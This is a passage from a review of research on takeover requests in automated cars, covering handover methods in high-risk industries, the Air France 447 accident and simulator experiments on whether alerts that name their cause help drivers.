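The theories also imply different amounts of explanation. Someone trying to build the driver's mental model would explain why a failed sensor stops the system from driving, while someone working from distributed awareness might leave that out of an urgent alert. A manufacturer could do both by explaining the system's limits before a journey and naming only the cause during a handover.

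### Handovers at work

Hospitals, control rooms and airlines have developed their own ways of handing over. Clark, Stanton and Revell (2019), in *Identified handover tools and techniques in high-risk domains*, found 19 such methods. About two thirds of the 83 papers they reviewed discuss standard protocols such as checklists and mnemonics, according to Safety Solutions' *Handover tools and techniques for high-risk industries*.

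Many hospital doctors use a mnemonic called I-PASS to hand over patients. The outgoing doctor covers how ill the patient is, the history, the jobs still to do and what might go wrong. The incoming doctor then summarises this aloud. Pilots do something similar, called a read-back, when they repeat an instruction to air traffic control so that the controller can catch a mishearing.

Control rooms often add a period of overlap. An incoming air traffic controller, for example, can watch the traffic beside the outgoing one before taking charge. Nuclear power plants also verify that the incoming operators understand the state of the plant.

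These methods depend on conditions that a driver may not have. Shift changes happen at known times, both people have trained for them, and the outgoing colleague can stay for a few minutes. A car approaching a planned exit could provide something similar if it requested the handover early and kept steering while the driver looked around, but it could not do this when it had just detected an obstacle.

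### Two drivers in one car

In *Conditionally and highly automated vehicle handover*, Clark, Stanton and Revell studied how such methods suit driving. They fitted a driving simulator with two steering wheels and had 40 participants, in pairs of strangers, pass control back and forth on a simulated motorway. One driver in effect played the automation. The drivers changed over about once a minute, whenever an experimenter tapped one of them on the shoulder, and each pair completed 36 handovers.

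In the first and last rounds, the pairs could hand over however they liked. In between, they tried four set methods in varying order. Two of these used a checklist covering hazards, lane, fuel, speed, the exit and the action required.

| Method | What the drivers did | Commonest praise (number of comments) | Commonest complaints (number of comments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist with read-back | The outgoing driver gave each item and the incoming driver repeated it | Safe (9) | Frustrating (9), inefficient (8) |
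| Guided questions | The outgoing driver asked about each item, such as what was in the left lane, and the incoming driver answered | Safe (8) | Inefficient (8), frustrating (5) |
| Open questions | The incoming driver asked whatever he or she wanted to know | Suited to the individual (10) | Inefficient (3), frustrating (3) |
| Countdown | The drivers waited 60 seconds and exchanged no information about the road | Efficient (6) | Unsafe (8), stressful (7) |

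Participants rated open questions and the countdown as less demanding and easier to use than either checklist method. Practice also changed how they handed over control when free to choose. At first, 85% of handovers were just a notification and a confirmation, with nothing about the road. By the last round, this had fallen to 30%, and the average number of kinds of information exchanged had risen from 0.39 to 1.6, though nobody chose to use read-back.

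The method also affected steering. In the five seconds after a handover, the car moved sideways faster following guided questions than following read-back or open questions. Clark and colleagues suggest that drivers had been searching the road for answers. If so, questions meant to improve drivers' awareness may briefly worsen their control of the car.

The countdown comes closest to a takeover request that gives no reason. It was easy to use, but one participant said they felt pressed to take over quickly and didn't always check everything. So ease of use is poor evidence that a driver has understood the situation. The experiment didn't measure understanding directly for any of the methods.

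The study also couldn't show drivers misreading the reason for a handover, because every handover had the same cause, a motorway exit, and both drivers knew it. The checklist had no item for the reason. When drivers could choose which items to mention, they mentioned the required action least often, perhaps because it never changed. In the van example, the "hazards" item might still have helped, and a question about what was in the exit lane would have made the driver look there.

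A full read-back would take too long here, though. If each of the six items took two seconds to give and 1.5 seconds to repeat, it would last 21 seconds. A car at 110 km/h covers about 640 metres in that time, and the van was only 300 metres away. The car would travel about 107 metres while a single item, the stopped van, was given and repeated. Full spoken checklists therefore suit planned handovers, while an urgent handover leaves time for little more than the cause.

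### Air France 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 had to take over from the autopilot without a clear explanation. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. *The limits of almost totally safe systems* (Work in Progress, 2017) recounts that search teams recovered the flight recorders from the ocean floor two years later. The BEA, the French accident investigation authority, reconstructed what happened in its final report.

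The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode that lacked the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift.

One co-pilot took control and pulled the nose up. After 11 seconds, the other remarked that they had lost the speed readings, but neither began the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds while the pilot flying mostly kept the nose up.

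The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. His colleagues told him they had lost control and didn't understand what was happening. By then the measured speed was falling so low that the computers rejected it as invalid, which silenced the stall warning. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the correct response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

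The BEA concluded that the crew never identified the stall. It also noted that no cockpit message clearly reported the inconsistent airspeeds that the computers had detected. The crew could see that the autopilot was off and read about several consequences of the fault, but they had to infer the fault itself.

Stanton, Salmon and colleagues write that the crew did not know why the autopilot had disconnected. One pilot's remark about lost speeds complicates this, because he had noticed the central symptom within seconds, but the crew didn't turn it into a diagnosis they could act on. In *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure*, Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2016) argue that the crew, cockpit and aircraft systems lost awareness together, not just the crew. Their analysis rightly draws attention to the missing message. But a clear message about airspeed might not have saved the crew,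 since they didn't respond correctly even when the stall warning warned them of the danger.

For cars, the Air France 447 crash is most relevant to sensor faults, where the driver also can't see the cause by looking outside. Pilots train for emergencies and work in pairs, and this crew had over four minutes, whereas a driver may have ten seconds. If the crew could fail to work out the cause, an untrained driver could too. However, the BEA found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, so they were less prepared than one would expect of professional pilots.

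Other differences favour the driver. A car can slow down and stop, and its driver can often see the road well enough to steer without knowing what has failed. The pilots, flying over the ocean at night, depended on their instruments. Other crews had also lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control. So although the crash shows how an unexplained handover can contribute to a disaster, we can't tell from it how often one will, even among pilots.

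### Can a car check what the driver has understood?

A human colleague can notice a puzzled look and explain again. A car has no mental model in the human sense, so saying that it shares one with the driver may be an overstatement. Klein and colleagues accepted much of this objection in 2004, writing that no existing or foreseeable automation could take a full part in human teamwork and that people would have to make up for what the machine lacked.

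In a simulator study by Sarter and Woods, airline pilots had entered altitude limits for their descent when air traffic control assigned them a different runway. Entering the new runway deleted the limits, and the only sign was that two indications disappeared from the displays. Four of the 18 pilots never noticed. Of the 14 who did, 12 noticed too late to keep the aircraft within the limits. A human co-pilot would have understood that the limits still applied.

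Like a gas analyser, a car can pass on useful information without understanding the situation as a person would. It does need a reasonable estimate of whether the driver has noticed what matters. *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) mentions early efforts to infer a person's state of mind from physiological measurements. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (Sester, Vollrath and Cheng, 2021) proposes a car that acts as a "friendly co-driver", picking out the important objects around it, including hidden ones, and directing the driver's attention to them. Gaze tracking could then check whether each object lay within the driver's visual attention. The paper sets out a research plan and reports no results.

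A driver's gaze is useful but incomplete evidence of whether they understood an alert. Suppose 100 drivers receive the van alert and 20 mistake it for an exit alert. Of the 80 who understand it, 72 look at the van within three seconds. Eight of the 20 who misread it also look at the van, because it is close to the exit sign. If the car repeats its warning to everyone who hasn't looked, it will reach 12 of the 20 drivers who need it and miss the other eight. It will also bother eight drivers who had already understood.

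The car could identify some of those eight from their actions. A driver who indicates and steers towards a stopped van has probably misunderstood, regardless of where she has looked. This evidence is stronger but comes later, when she has less time to respond.

A car that adapts to its driver also becomes harder to predict, as Klein and colleagues warn. If the car repeats a warning only when the driver seems to have missed something, the same cause won't always produce the same sequence of warnings. She might then mistake the repeat for a warning about a second hazard and look for that instead.

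## Simulator experiments with more than one possible cause

To detect when drivers misread a takeover request, researchers need a situation with at least two plausible causes, and they need to know which one is real. They can meet both requirements in a simulator. Matsuo and colleagues have come closest to such a test, with a simulated Level 3 car that often encountered fog and a bend at the same time.

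### Fog, bends and three messages

Besides bends with a radius below 230 metres, the car could not handle fog that cut visibility below 40 metres. It could handle gentler bends and thinner fog. The 45 participants were 22 to 28 years old, held Japanese driving licences and had never used an automated driving system. The researchers divided them at random into three groups of 15. Each group heard a different recorded message when the car issued a request:

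- The first group heard only "Take over! Take over!", which lasted two seconds.
- The second group heard a trigger cue as well, such as "Sharp curve, take over!", repeated once. This lasted four seconds.
- The third group heard the same trigger cue and, later, a ten-second reason explanation. For a bend, it told them that the car has difficulty recognising lanes and vehicles ahead when the radius is below 230 metres.

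The explanation began five seconds after the driver switched the automation back on. Drivers in this group did so an average of about 35 seconds after taking over, so the explanation came too late to help with the handover it described. It was meant to prepare them for later handovers.

Before driving, every participant read a manual that described both limits. The researchers also included limits that never came up, such as icy roads and tunnel entrances, to make the two less conspicuous. Each participant then drove the same 14 trials in the same order.

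| Trials | Fog | Road | Did the car issue a request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 6, 9 | Thin | Sharp bend (180, 170 and 160 m) | Yes, because of the bend |
| 2, 4, 8 | Thin | Gentle bend (280, 300 and 330 m) | No |
| 3, 5, 7 | Thick | Gentle bend (290, 310 and 320 m) | Yes, because of the fog |
| 10 | None | Sharp bend (150 m) | Yes, because of the bend |
| 11 | Thick | Straight | Yes, because of the fog |
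| 12 | None | Gentle bend (330 m) | No |
| 13 | Thin | Straight | No |
| 14 | None | Sharp bend (150 m) | No, although the car needed the driver |

Only the first nine trials were ambiguous, and even in those, a participant who compared them carefully could have identified both limits after three trials without any cue. Trials 1 and 2 had the same thin fog, but only trial 1, which had the sharper bend, brought a request. Trial 3 had a slightly gentler bend than trial 2 but thicker fog, and the request returned. Drivers on real roads rarely get such clear comparisons, since weeks may pass between requests.

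In trial 14 the researchers simulated a failure of the alert. The car approached the bend in clear weather, issued no takeover request and switched off its automation when it reached its limit. A driver who did nothing hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later, after another 33 metres.

### What the three groups did

After the last trial, participants took a comprehension test. They read a list of the conditions in the first 13 trials and answered whether the car could drive itself in each.

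| Result | "Take over" only | Trigger cue | Trigger cue and reason |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Median comprehension score, out of 13 | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Took over before the automation switched off in trial 14, out of 15 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Crashed in trial 14, out of 15 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

If no driver who took over early crashed, then another four drivers in each of the first two groups, and two in the third, avoided a crash in the 1.5 seconds after the automation switched off.

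The differences in comprehension between all three groups were statistically significant. The behaviour in trial 14 is harder to interpret. Drivers who had heard explanations took over earlier than those who had heard only "take over" (p = 0.005, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the messages had no effect). They also took over earlier than drivers who had heard the cue alone, but that difference was not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.070).

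The counts show a similar pattern. Matsuo and colleagues found a significant association between message and crashes across the three groups together (p = 0.044, Fisher's exact test). The same test gives p ≈ 0.08 when it compares only the six crashes with the cue alone and the one with the explanation. For early takeovers, 5 with the cue alone and 12 with the explanation, it gives p ≈ 0.025, which rises to about 0.08 after a correction for comparing three pairs of groups. The explanation probably added something to the cue, but with 15 people per group the evidence is weak. There is no sign that the cue alone prevented crashes, since six drivers crashed with it and seven without.

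An earlier pilot study had pointed the same way. Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Driver’s Comprehension of ADS’s System Limitations*, put 20 people aged 22 to 26 through the same 14 trials. Ten heard "take over" and ten heard the cue and the explanation. The median scores were 8 and 13, and five drivers in the first group crashed, compared with one in the second. The paper's abstract calls the difference in crashes a significant reduction in the probability of a collision, but the paper's own test gave p = 0.141. The pilot also had no group that heard the cue alone, so it could not separate the effect of the cue from that of the explanation, which is why the later experiment added such a group.

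Workload did not differ between the groups in the main experiment (p = 0.427). Participants rated it once, after all the driving, so the result can't show whether a longer message burdened drivers while they were trying to take over.

Matsuo and colleagues also found that people with higher comprehension scores tended to take over earlier in trial 14. The rank correlation was modest, at 0.35 (1 would be a perfect match), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.58. It may not reflect a link between understanding and behaviour. The calculation pools the three groups, and the group that heard explanations did better on both measures. If the explanations led drivers to take over earlier for another reason, such as by making them more wary, that would also produce a correlation. Participants also took the test after trial 14, so a driver who had just hit the guardrail had learned something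 about sharp bends before answering.

### What the comprehension test could detect

Someone who blamed the wrong cause in the ambiguous trials should have answered some of the test questions wrongly, but many of the questions can't reveal such an error. For example, a driver who thought that thin fog had triggered the request in trial 1 would give the correct answer for the wrong reason when asked whether the car can drive itself in thin fog on a sharp bend. The correct answer is that it can't.

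Scoring some possible beliefs against the published answer sheet shows how much they overlap.

| What the driver believes | Score out of 13 |
|---|---:|
| The car can't handle sharp bends or thick fog (correct) | 13 |
| Only thick fog defeats it | 9 |
| Only sharp bends defeat it | 9 |
| Any fog defeats it, and bends never do | 8 |
| Any bend defeats it, and fog never does | 8 |
| It can't handle any of the listed conditions | 8 |

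The groups that heard only "take over" had median scores of 9 in the main experiment and 8 in the pilot. A driver would score 9 by believing that the car can handle everything except thick fog, or everything except sharp bends. A driver would score 8 by believing that it can handle everything except fog, everything except bends, or nothing at all. The answers to individual questions could distinguish between these beliefs, but both papers report only totals.

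The wording of the test probably helped the groups that had heard cues. The answer sheet labels each condition "thick fog" or "thin fog", and "sharp curve" or "slight curve", which are nearly the words of the spoken messages. Every line also states whether visibility was above or below 40 metres. A participant who remembered hearing "sharp curve" and "thick fog" could score 13 without knowing either limit or being able to recognise it on the road. The explanations also repeated the thresholds behind the questions, four times each. High scores therefore show that participants remembered what they had heard for the length of a two-hour session, but not whether they would recognise a 200-metre bend on an unfamiliar road a month later.

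### Why the final trial tests something else

Trial 14 was a silent failure, so drivers had no request to misread. There was also no fog to confuse them. To take over in time, they had to see the bend, recall that the car couldn't handle it and notice that the alert was missing. Four trials earlier, they had met an identical bend in clear weather, with a request, so some may have remembered that they had needed to take over there.

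This test is still valuable, because a driver who knows a car's limits has some protection when its alerts fail. But it resembles Level 2 driving more than Level 3, because Matsuo and colleagues gave participants no other task, so they were free to watch the road throughout. A Level 3 driver answering an email might not have looked up, however well she knew the limits.

The signs beside the simulated road, which showed how tight each bend was, may be why the explanation worked where the cue did not. Someone who had repeatedly heard the figure of 230 metres could use a sign to judge whether the car would manage the bend, while "sharp curve" doesn't specify how sharp is too sharp. This would explain why two groups with nearly equal test scores behaved so differently, but it is an inference, because the experiment didn't record whether anyone used the signs.

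Only the six ambiguous trials with a request bear on misreading. Neither paper reports how quickly drivers responded in these trials, whether they steered or braked first, or whether they slowed for the bend. These measures might not have revealed a misreading anyway, because slowing down is a suitable response to both causes. The claim that drivers hesitate between two visible causes motivated both experiments, but neither tested it.

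### Other ways of varying the cause

In 2018, Körber, Prasch and Bengler ran a simulator experiment in which they explained takeover requests to drivers afterwards. Matsuo and colleagues cite it as a forerunner of their own. Forty participants went through three takeovers whose causes ranged from obvious to obscure. Half heard an explanation 14 seconds after each request, and the other half heard none.

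The researchers found that unexplained requests did not erode trust in the automation. Among drivers who received no explanations, trust stayed the same after all three takeovers, while among those who did, it fell after a takeover caused by roadworks. Both groups rated the system as acceptable before the drive and just as acceptable afterwards. The clearest benefit of the explanations was that drivers felt more strongly that they understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers.

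A driver's feeling that she understands an alert is weak evidence that she does. The driver in the van example would also have said that she understood why the car had alerted her. Matsuo and colleagues point out that the 2018 experiment didn't check whether participants had understood correctly, and they designed their own comprehension test partly to fill that gap.

A later experiment put two possible causes into every takeover. In *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (2021), Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues had 23 people aged 21 to 29 play a number puzzle on a tablet while a simulated car drove them through a city. In each of four drives, the car approached roadworks while another road user did something dangerous nearby, such as weaving between lanes or carrying an unsecured load. Fifteen seconds before the roadworks, a beep signalled that the driver should take over. Depending on the drive,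 the beep came alone, with a warning 15 seconds earlier, with a spoken explanation just afterwards, or with an early warning that included the explanation.

A driver who heard only the beep could have blamed the roadworks or the other vehicle, but after each drive the researchers asked about trust and workload, not about the cause. The beep alone made people feel the most rushed, and 16 of the 23 participants ranked it last, while 13 ranked the early warning with an explanation first. One participant who had heard the explanation straight after the beep forgot to take over "because the explanation distracted me". Another preferred an early warning without a reason, because it left time to assess the situation independently. That may work for a driver who reads scenes well, but it also leaves room for a wrong guess about the cause.

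*Improving Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Yao, 2021) compared takeover requests after a sudden system failure with requests at the edge of the operational design domain. Drivers reacted faster after a failure but steered less well, while their braking and acceleration didn't differ significantly. The automation switched off at once in the failures but kept driving for a while at the edge of the domain, so the difference in steering may come entirely from the time available rather than from drivers knowing that something had broken.

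### Teaching the limits in advance

If explanations help by teaching drivers what the car can't do, a manufacturer or driving school could teach the same thing before the first journey. Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki (2021), in *How Does Explanation-Based Knowledge Influence Driver Take-Over in Conditional Driving Automation?*, tested this with 100 people who had never used automated driving. They compared five kinds of instruction:

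- no explanation;
- the fact that the system has limits;
- what a takeover request means;
- some typical scenes in which the system reaches a limit;
- all of these together.

Learning about typical scenes raised the share of successful takeovers from 55% to 95%. Learning what a takeover request means cut drivers' response time to their first request from 5.48 to 3.62 seconds. Learning typical scenes also prepared drivers better than trying to cover every possible situation, and it helped even in situations that nobody had explained to them. This suggests that drivers who know a few good examples can recognise a related problem.

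It is less clear how long such teaching lasts. Matsuo and colleagues justify repeated explanations by arguing that, after a few requests, drivers easily forget what they learned beforehand. Zhou and colleagues describe their own effect more mildly, saying it "dwindles but does not vanish" with experience. The gap between instructed and uninstructed drivers may also have shrunk because the uninstructed drivers, who gained experience with every request, caught up. To distinguish forgetting from catching up, researchers would need to bring instructed drivers back after a break and test their knowledge again.

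In a test-track study, *Effects of explanation-based knowledge regarding system functions and driver's roles*, Zhou, Kamijo and colleagues (2021) recruited 32 younger drivers (average age 37) and 24 older drivers (average age 71), who all did another task while the car drove. Half knew only that they might occasionally have to take over. The other half had also learned what the alert looked and sounded like and had heard examples of situations that would trigger it. In both age groups, the better-informed drivers took over successfully more often at every request, of which there were ten for the younger drivers and nine for the older. This extends the finding well beyond students in their twenties. It doesn't show that knowing the causes made the difference, though, because recognising the alert could have been enough.

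Researchers who study Level 2 systems are more sceptical about teaching drivers the systems' limits. DeGuzman (2023) argues that there are too many limits for drivers to learn and remember. In a survey for the same thesis, among drivers who had already used such systems, knowledge of the limits had no significant effect on trust or on how far they intended to rely on the system. *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2022) compared training about limits with training that stressed the driver's responsibility. The two produced similar knowledge and similar intentions to rely on the system.

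In a simulator study, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), DeGuzman and colleagues compared drivers trained on their responsibilities, drivers trained on the automation's limits, and drivers with no training. Drivers trained on their responsibilities took fewer long glances at another task when there was no sign of trouble ahead. The group trained on limits took over more slowly than both other groups. They may have been checking the scene against a list of those limits before acting, but that is a guess.

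These results conflict less than they seem to. For a Level 2 driver, a general habit of vigilance is preparation for any of the car's limits. A Level 3 driver has a few seconds to interpret an alert, and knowing the likely causes leaves fewer possibilities to consider. Both lines of research are also evidence against the long lists of limits that owner's manuals usually give. A few typical examples seem to help Level 3 drivers more.

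Teaching drivers about limits can also leave them unprepared in other ways. In *Impacts of In-vehicle Alert Systems on Situational Awareness and Driving Performance*, Souders, Agrawal and Peeta (2022) showed all participants a video about the limits of a simulated Level 3 car. For one group, the video ended with a reminder to stay ready to take over. For the other, it ended with the benefits that more advanced automation might bring. The ending made little difference to how people watched the road or took over, but some aspects of their takeovers improved with practice.

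In their car, a single chime meant that the car was unsure whether it could manage the road ahead, and three quick chimes meant that the driver had to take over. In one drive, a bus hid a broken-down vehicle, and the car gave both signals with eight seconds to spare. In the other two drives, the car gave only the first signal and then changed lane or braked late. A driver who mistook the single chime for a takeover request could reasonably have taken control, even though the chime meant only that the car was unsure. Neither signal gave a cause, and a driver behind the bus who looked for one would have seen nothing wrong.

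A car can also teach drivers about its limits while it is driving. In *Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results* (2021), one group of participants saw what the simulated car recognised on a head-up display. They learned correctly that it recognised only other vehicles. Some were looking at the display when a risk appeared, which may have delayed their response. Matsuo and colleagues avoided this possible delay by giving their explanations only after the handover.

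Drivers could also learn a good first response that doesn't depend on the cause. Yao trained people to stay calm when they heard the request, check the traffic around them and only then take over smoothly. The training reduced sharp steering and helped them keep their lane slightly more steadily, and the improvement generally remained a week later. This habit gives a driver who has misread the request a chance to see the van before she steers towards it. It would be less useful to someone who checks the road, sees nothing wrong and concludes that the car has made a mistake.

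### Asking drivers what they thought had happened

The simplest way to measure misattribution is to ask drivers, straight after a request, what they think caused it. Matsuo and colleagues waited until the end of the session and asked about the car's general abilities. Wiehr and colleagues questioned participants after every handover, but about other things. Some researchers include whether drivers understood why the takeover was necessary in a broader score for situation awareness. That score can rise simply because drivers look at the hazard sooner, so researchers can't tell from it how many drivers had the wrong cause in mind. The most direct evidence still comes from the driving assessors who thought aloud on real roads, but neither their remarks nor these experiments show how often drivers misread requests.

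An experiment could measure this kind of misreading with existing equipment. The simulated car would make the same takeover request at the same place before a motorway exit, sometimes because the stretch of road approved for automated driving was ending and sometimes because a van was blocking the exit lane. Three seconds later, the simulator would pause for half the participants, who would name the cause and rate how sure they were. The other half would keep driving, so that researchers could see what people do uninterrupted. Unlike fog and a bend, these causes call for different actions, so a wrong belief about the cause should show in how people steer.

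Once an experimenter asks about causes, participants will start looking for them, so only each person's first answer reflects what drivers normally do. Such a study therefore has to be larger than any single comparison described here. If 30% of drivers misread a plain request and 10% misread one with a trigger cue, researchers would need about 62 first answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold. That is roughly four times as many people as Matsuo and colleagues had.

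The researchers would also need to count "I don't know" separately. Matsuo and colleagues offered that answer in their comprehension test but gave it no points, the same as a wrong answer. A driver who knows she doesn't know the cause may slow down and keep looking for it, while one who is sure the exit caused the handover has no reason to.

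## Simulator experiments on what the alert should say

Drivers may misread takeover requests because the alert leaves out the cause, so researchers have tried adding it with spoken warnings, road signs projected onto the windscreen and shapes drawn around obstacles. Drivers usually like the extra information, but it is harder to show that they drive better with it. The clearest improvement came from displays that showed drivers where it was safe to go, but not why they had to take over.

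### Naming the cause

Four experiments by German researchers compared alerts that gave a reason with plainer ones. Walch, Lange and colleagues (2015), in *Autonomous Driving*, put a "Caution: Fog" alert before the takeover request, on screen and in speech. Radlmayr (2020), in *Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, projected a road sign showing the cause into the driver's view, along with the distance to the system's limit and two arrows marking its position. Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, tested four levels of detail, each with and without speech. In the fourth experiment, by Wiehr and colleagues, the simulated car gave its reason either with an early warning or straight after the beep.

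| Experiment | Participants | What they did | What the reason changed in behaviour or recall | What it changed in opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walch and colleagues | 30, aged 20 to 36 | Watched videos in a simulator, then drove into fog | They took the wheel later, counting from the first warning | They felt more comfortable |
| Radlmayr | 40, aged 21 to 75 | Did a visual task in a simulator, then had seven seconds to take over | No significant change in takeover time or steering | They rated safety, usability and satisfaction higher |
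| Colley and colleagues | 225, average age 31 | Watched a one-minute video on their own computers | They remembered no more of the scene | No significant difference from a plain alert |
| Wiehr and colleagues | 23, aged 21 to 29 | Played a number puzzle in a simulator, then took over before roadworks | Not reported | They preferred an early warning, with or without a reason |

None of the four experiments was a good test of whether giving a reason prevents misattribution, so their results are less discouraging than they look. The delay that Walch and colleagues found comes partly from how they measured it. They timed drivers from the first warning, and the fog alert came two seconds before the request to take over. A driver who looked up at once and waited for the request would therefore count as slow.

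Colley and colleagues used a less direct measure of driving, asking people questions about a video. It showed a car approaching roadworks, with the request to take over appearing 11 seconds before the end. Viewers were then asked how many people were at the roadworks, what the speed limit was, whether their car had overtaken a truck, and what colour the car in front was. They averaged 1.16 correct answers out of four, whether they saw only a plain request or also saw the reason for it. With speech added, the averages were 1.12 for the plain request and 1.20 for the request with a reason.

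Nobody asked the viewers why the car was handing back control, which was the one thing they could have learned from the reason in the alert. More detailed displays raised the scores to between 1.40 and 1.84, but those displays included the speed limit, so some viewers could read one of the answers off the screen. With silent displays, 16 of 25 viewers knew the limit when it was shown along with other data, compared with 2 of 25 when only the reason was shown. A comparison group that received no alert scored 1.72. Everyone was instructed to watch the whole journey attentively, so the alert didn't have to draw anyone's attention back from a task such as reading email.

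Colley and colleagues conclude that telling drivers they need to take over is enough. Their data support only the narrower claim that a few words about roadworks don't help attentive viewers remember the colour of a car.

### What the Munich drivers gained

Radlmayr's experiment deals more directly with hidden causes. He used two situations, one with an obvious reason for the request (moving roadworks, with a warning vehicle in view) and one without (a tight bend just as heavy rain began). In both situations, half the drivers saw the new display and the other half saw only the standard symbols. Both groups heard the same double beep.

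The display made the reason seem much clearer to drivers. At the bend, drivers with the display rated the obviousness of the cause at 3.55 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.00 for drivers without it. But they didn't take over faster. Average takeover times ranged from 2.95 to 3.64 seconds across the two groups and situations, with no significant differences.

There was little room for improvement because neither situation had an obstacle or other traffic. A driver who misunderstood the request could still do well by holding the wheel and following the road. A fault in the simulation also left the automation controlling the speed after most drivers had taken over, so Radlmayr had to discard the braking data, the measure most likely to show whether drivers had prepared for a bend.

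Where drivers looked is more informative. At the bend, drivers without the display spent 12.8% of the takeover looking at the instrument cluster, compared with 5.7% for those with it. Radlmayr suggests that the drivers without it were looking there for the reason for the takeover. Drivers with the display also kept their eyes on the road for more of the time, 77.5% against 66.0%. But he counted every glance through the windscreen as a glance at the road, and the new sign and arrows appeared in the same area, so some of that difference may be time spent reading the display.

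However, in nine of the 80 takeovers, the driver did nothing before the car reached its limit, and the sample sizes in the thesis imply that seven of these were in the group with the display. This difference could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.15), but seeing a distance count down on the windscreen may also have made waiting seem acceptable.

An earlier draft of the display used a translucent bar across the road to show where the system's ability ended, but a driver could easily have read it as an instruction. Four specialists who tried it thought it would make drivers brake to a stop because it looked like a stop line, so Radlmayr replaced it with arrows at the roadside.

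### Early notice or a reason?

The rankings that Wiehr and colleagues collected help separate the value of an early warning from that of an explanation. On a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), the early warning averaged 1.70 with a reason and 1.87 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.648). The beep averaged 2.83 when a reason followed immediately and 3.61 on its own, but this difference also wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

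So people liked the early warning mainly for the extra 15 seconds. Adding a reason may even have reduced that benefit. On a 20-point scale of time pressure, participants gave the early warning an average of 2.5 without a reason and 5.4 with one, close to the 6.6 they gave the beep alone. Eight of the 23 said that the early warning with a reason took too long or contained too much information.

Such early notice isn't always possible. Wiehr and colleagues acknowledge that no car could predict 30 seconds ahead that a nearby driver will run a red light. They suggest that cars could pass reports of erratic drivers to cars further away, which would help only those that weren't already close.

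### Showing a way out

*Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2019), an experiment with 25 drivers, provides the strongest evidence that an alert's content can change drivers' decisions. The simulated car drove at 110 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway while the driver played a game on a tablet. When the car was 12 seconds from hitting a slower vehicle ahead, the seat vibrated and the driver had to take over. A group of faster cars was approaching in the left-hand lane, either 165 metres behind, which left time to move over, or 50 metres behind, which meant the driver had to brake and wait.

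Every driver tried four versions of the request. In the simplest, the seat only vibrated. The second added a blue sphere around the slow vehicle to mark it as the cause. The third laid a green "carpet" over the left lane when it was free, or a red barrier beside it when it wasn't. The fourth showed a green arrow pointing left for a lane change or a red arrow pointing backwards for braking.

| Display | Braked needlessly when the lane was free | Moved over in time when the lane was free | Waited correctly when the lane was occupied | Median time to change into a free lane |
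|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vibration only | 12% | 96% | 77% | 7.0 s |
| Sphere around the slow vehicle | 33% | 87% | 79% | 6.7 s |
| Carpet or barrier | 3% | 100% | 85% | 5.5 s |
| Arrow | 7% | 100% | 84% | 5.5 s |

The displays made no significant difference to when drivers first moved the steering wheel, which they did after 2.0 to 2.3 seconds in every condition. Drivers reacted to the vibration before deciding what to do, and the carpet and arrow helped only with the decision. With either of them, drivers changed into a free lane about 1.5 seconds sooner than with vibration alone, or about 44 metres at the car's initial speed.

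Drivers braked needlessly nearly three times as often with the sphere, which pointed out the cause of the request, as without it. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that drivers may have found the sphere unclear or taken it as a sign of danger. But the instructions had already told participants that every request would come because of a slow vehicle ahead, so the sphere told them nothing new about the cause. The carpet and arrow showed them what they still needed to know, which was whether the left lane was free. The experiment shows that information helps when it settles the driver's uncertainty. In the van example, the driver is uncertain about the cause, so the sphere's results don't show that pointing it out would be useless or harmful there.

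The order of events may also have put the sphere at a disadvantage. With the other three displays, situations that called for braking alternated strictly with those that called for a lane change, so an observant driver could predict the next one. The order was less regular with the sphere.

When the lane was occupied, drivers given the red arrow still made the wrong choice about one time in six, even though the advice was correct. They may have missed the arrow or judged that they could fit in.

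### Newer work on informative cues

More recent simulator studies have often kept the alert's wording the same and varied something else. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), for example, the researchers varied the hazard and the participants' other task, but always played the same general request to take control. That design can show how being mentally busy affects a takeover, but not whether a better message would have helped.

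In *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026) varied the content of the alert in a laboratory task with 45 people. Participants watched videos of a car on an empty four-lane road. A symbol then warned them that they would have to change lane or speed, and only some of the symbols indicated which. A traffic sign showed the exact task, and participants responded by pressing one of two buttons. In half the trials, they first had to decide whether a string of letters was a real German word, which simulated an interruption such as a phone call.

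Knowing the type of action in advance cut the average response from 628 to 585 milliseconds. The benefit was 50 milliseconds without an interruption and still 37 with one. Errors were below 1% on average with either kind of cue. A car at 110 km/h travels only about 1.3 metres in 43 milliseconds, so the direct gain is tiny. To be useful on the road, an informative cue would have to prevent wrong decisions, and this task was too easy to produce many of them.

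The experiment is at most indirectly relevant to naming a cause, because "lane" or "speed" told participants what kind of response to prepare, not what was wrong. Wright and colleagues studied cues that described the surroundings or the threat. Berger and colleagues, summarizing earlier work of this kind, report that more information about the hazard improved situation awareness, as judged from eye movements. That result is more promising for a driver who needs to spot a hazard such as a van.

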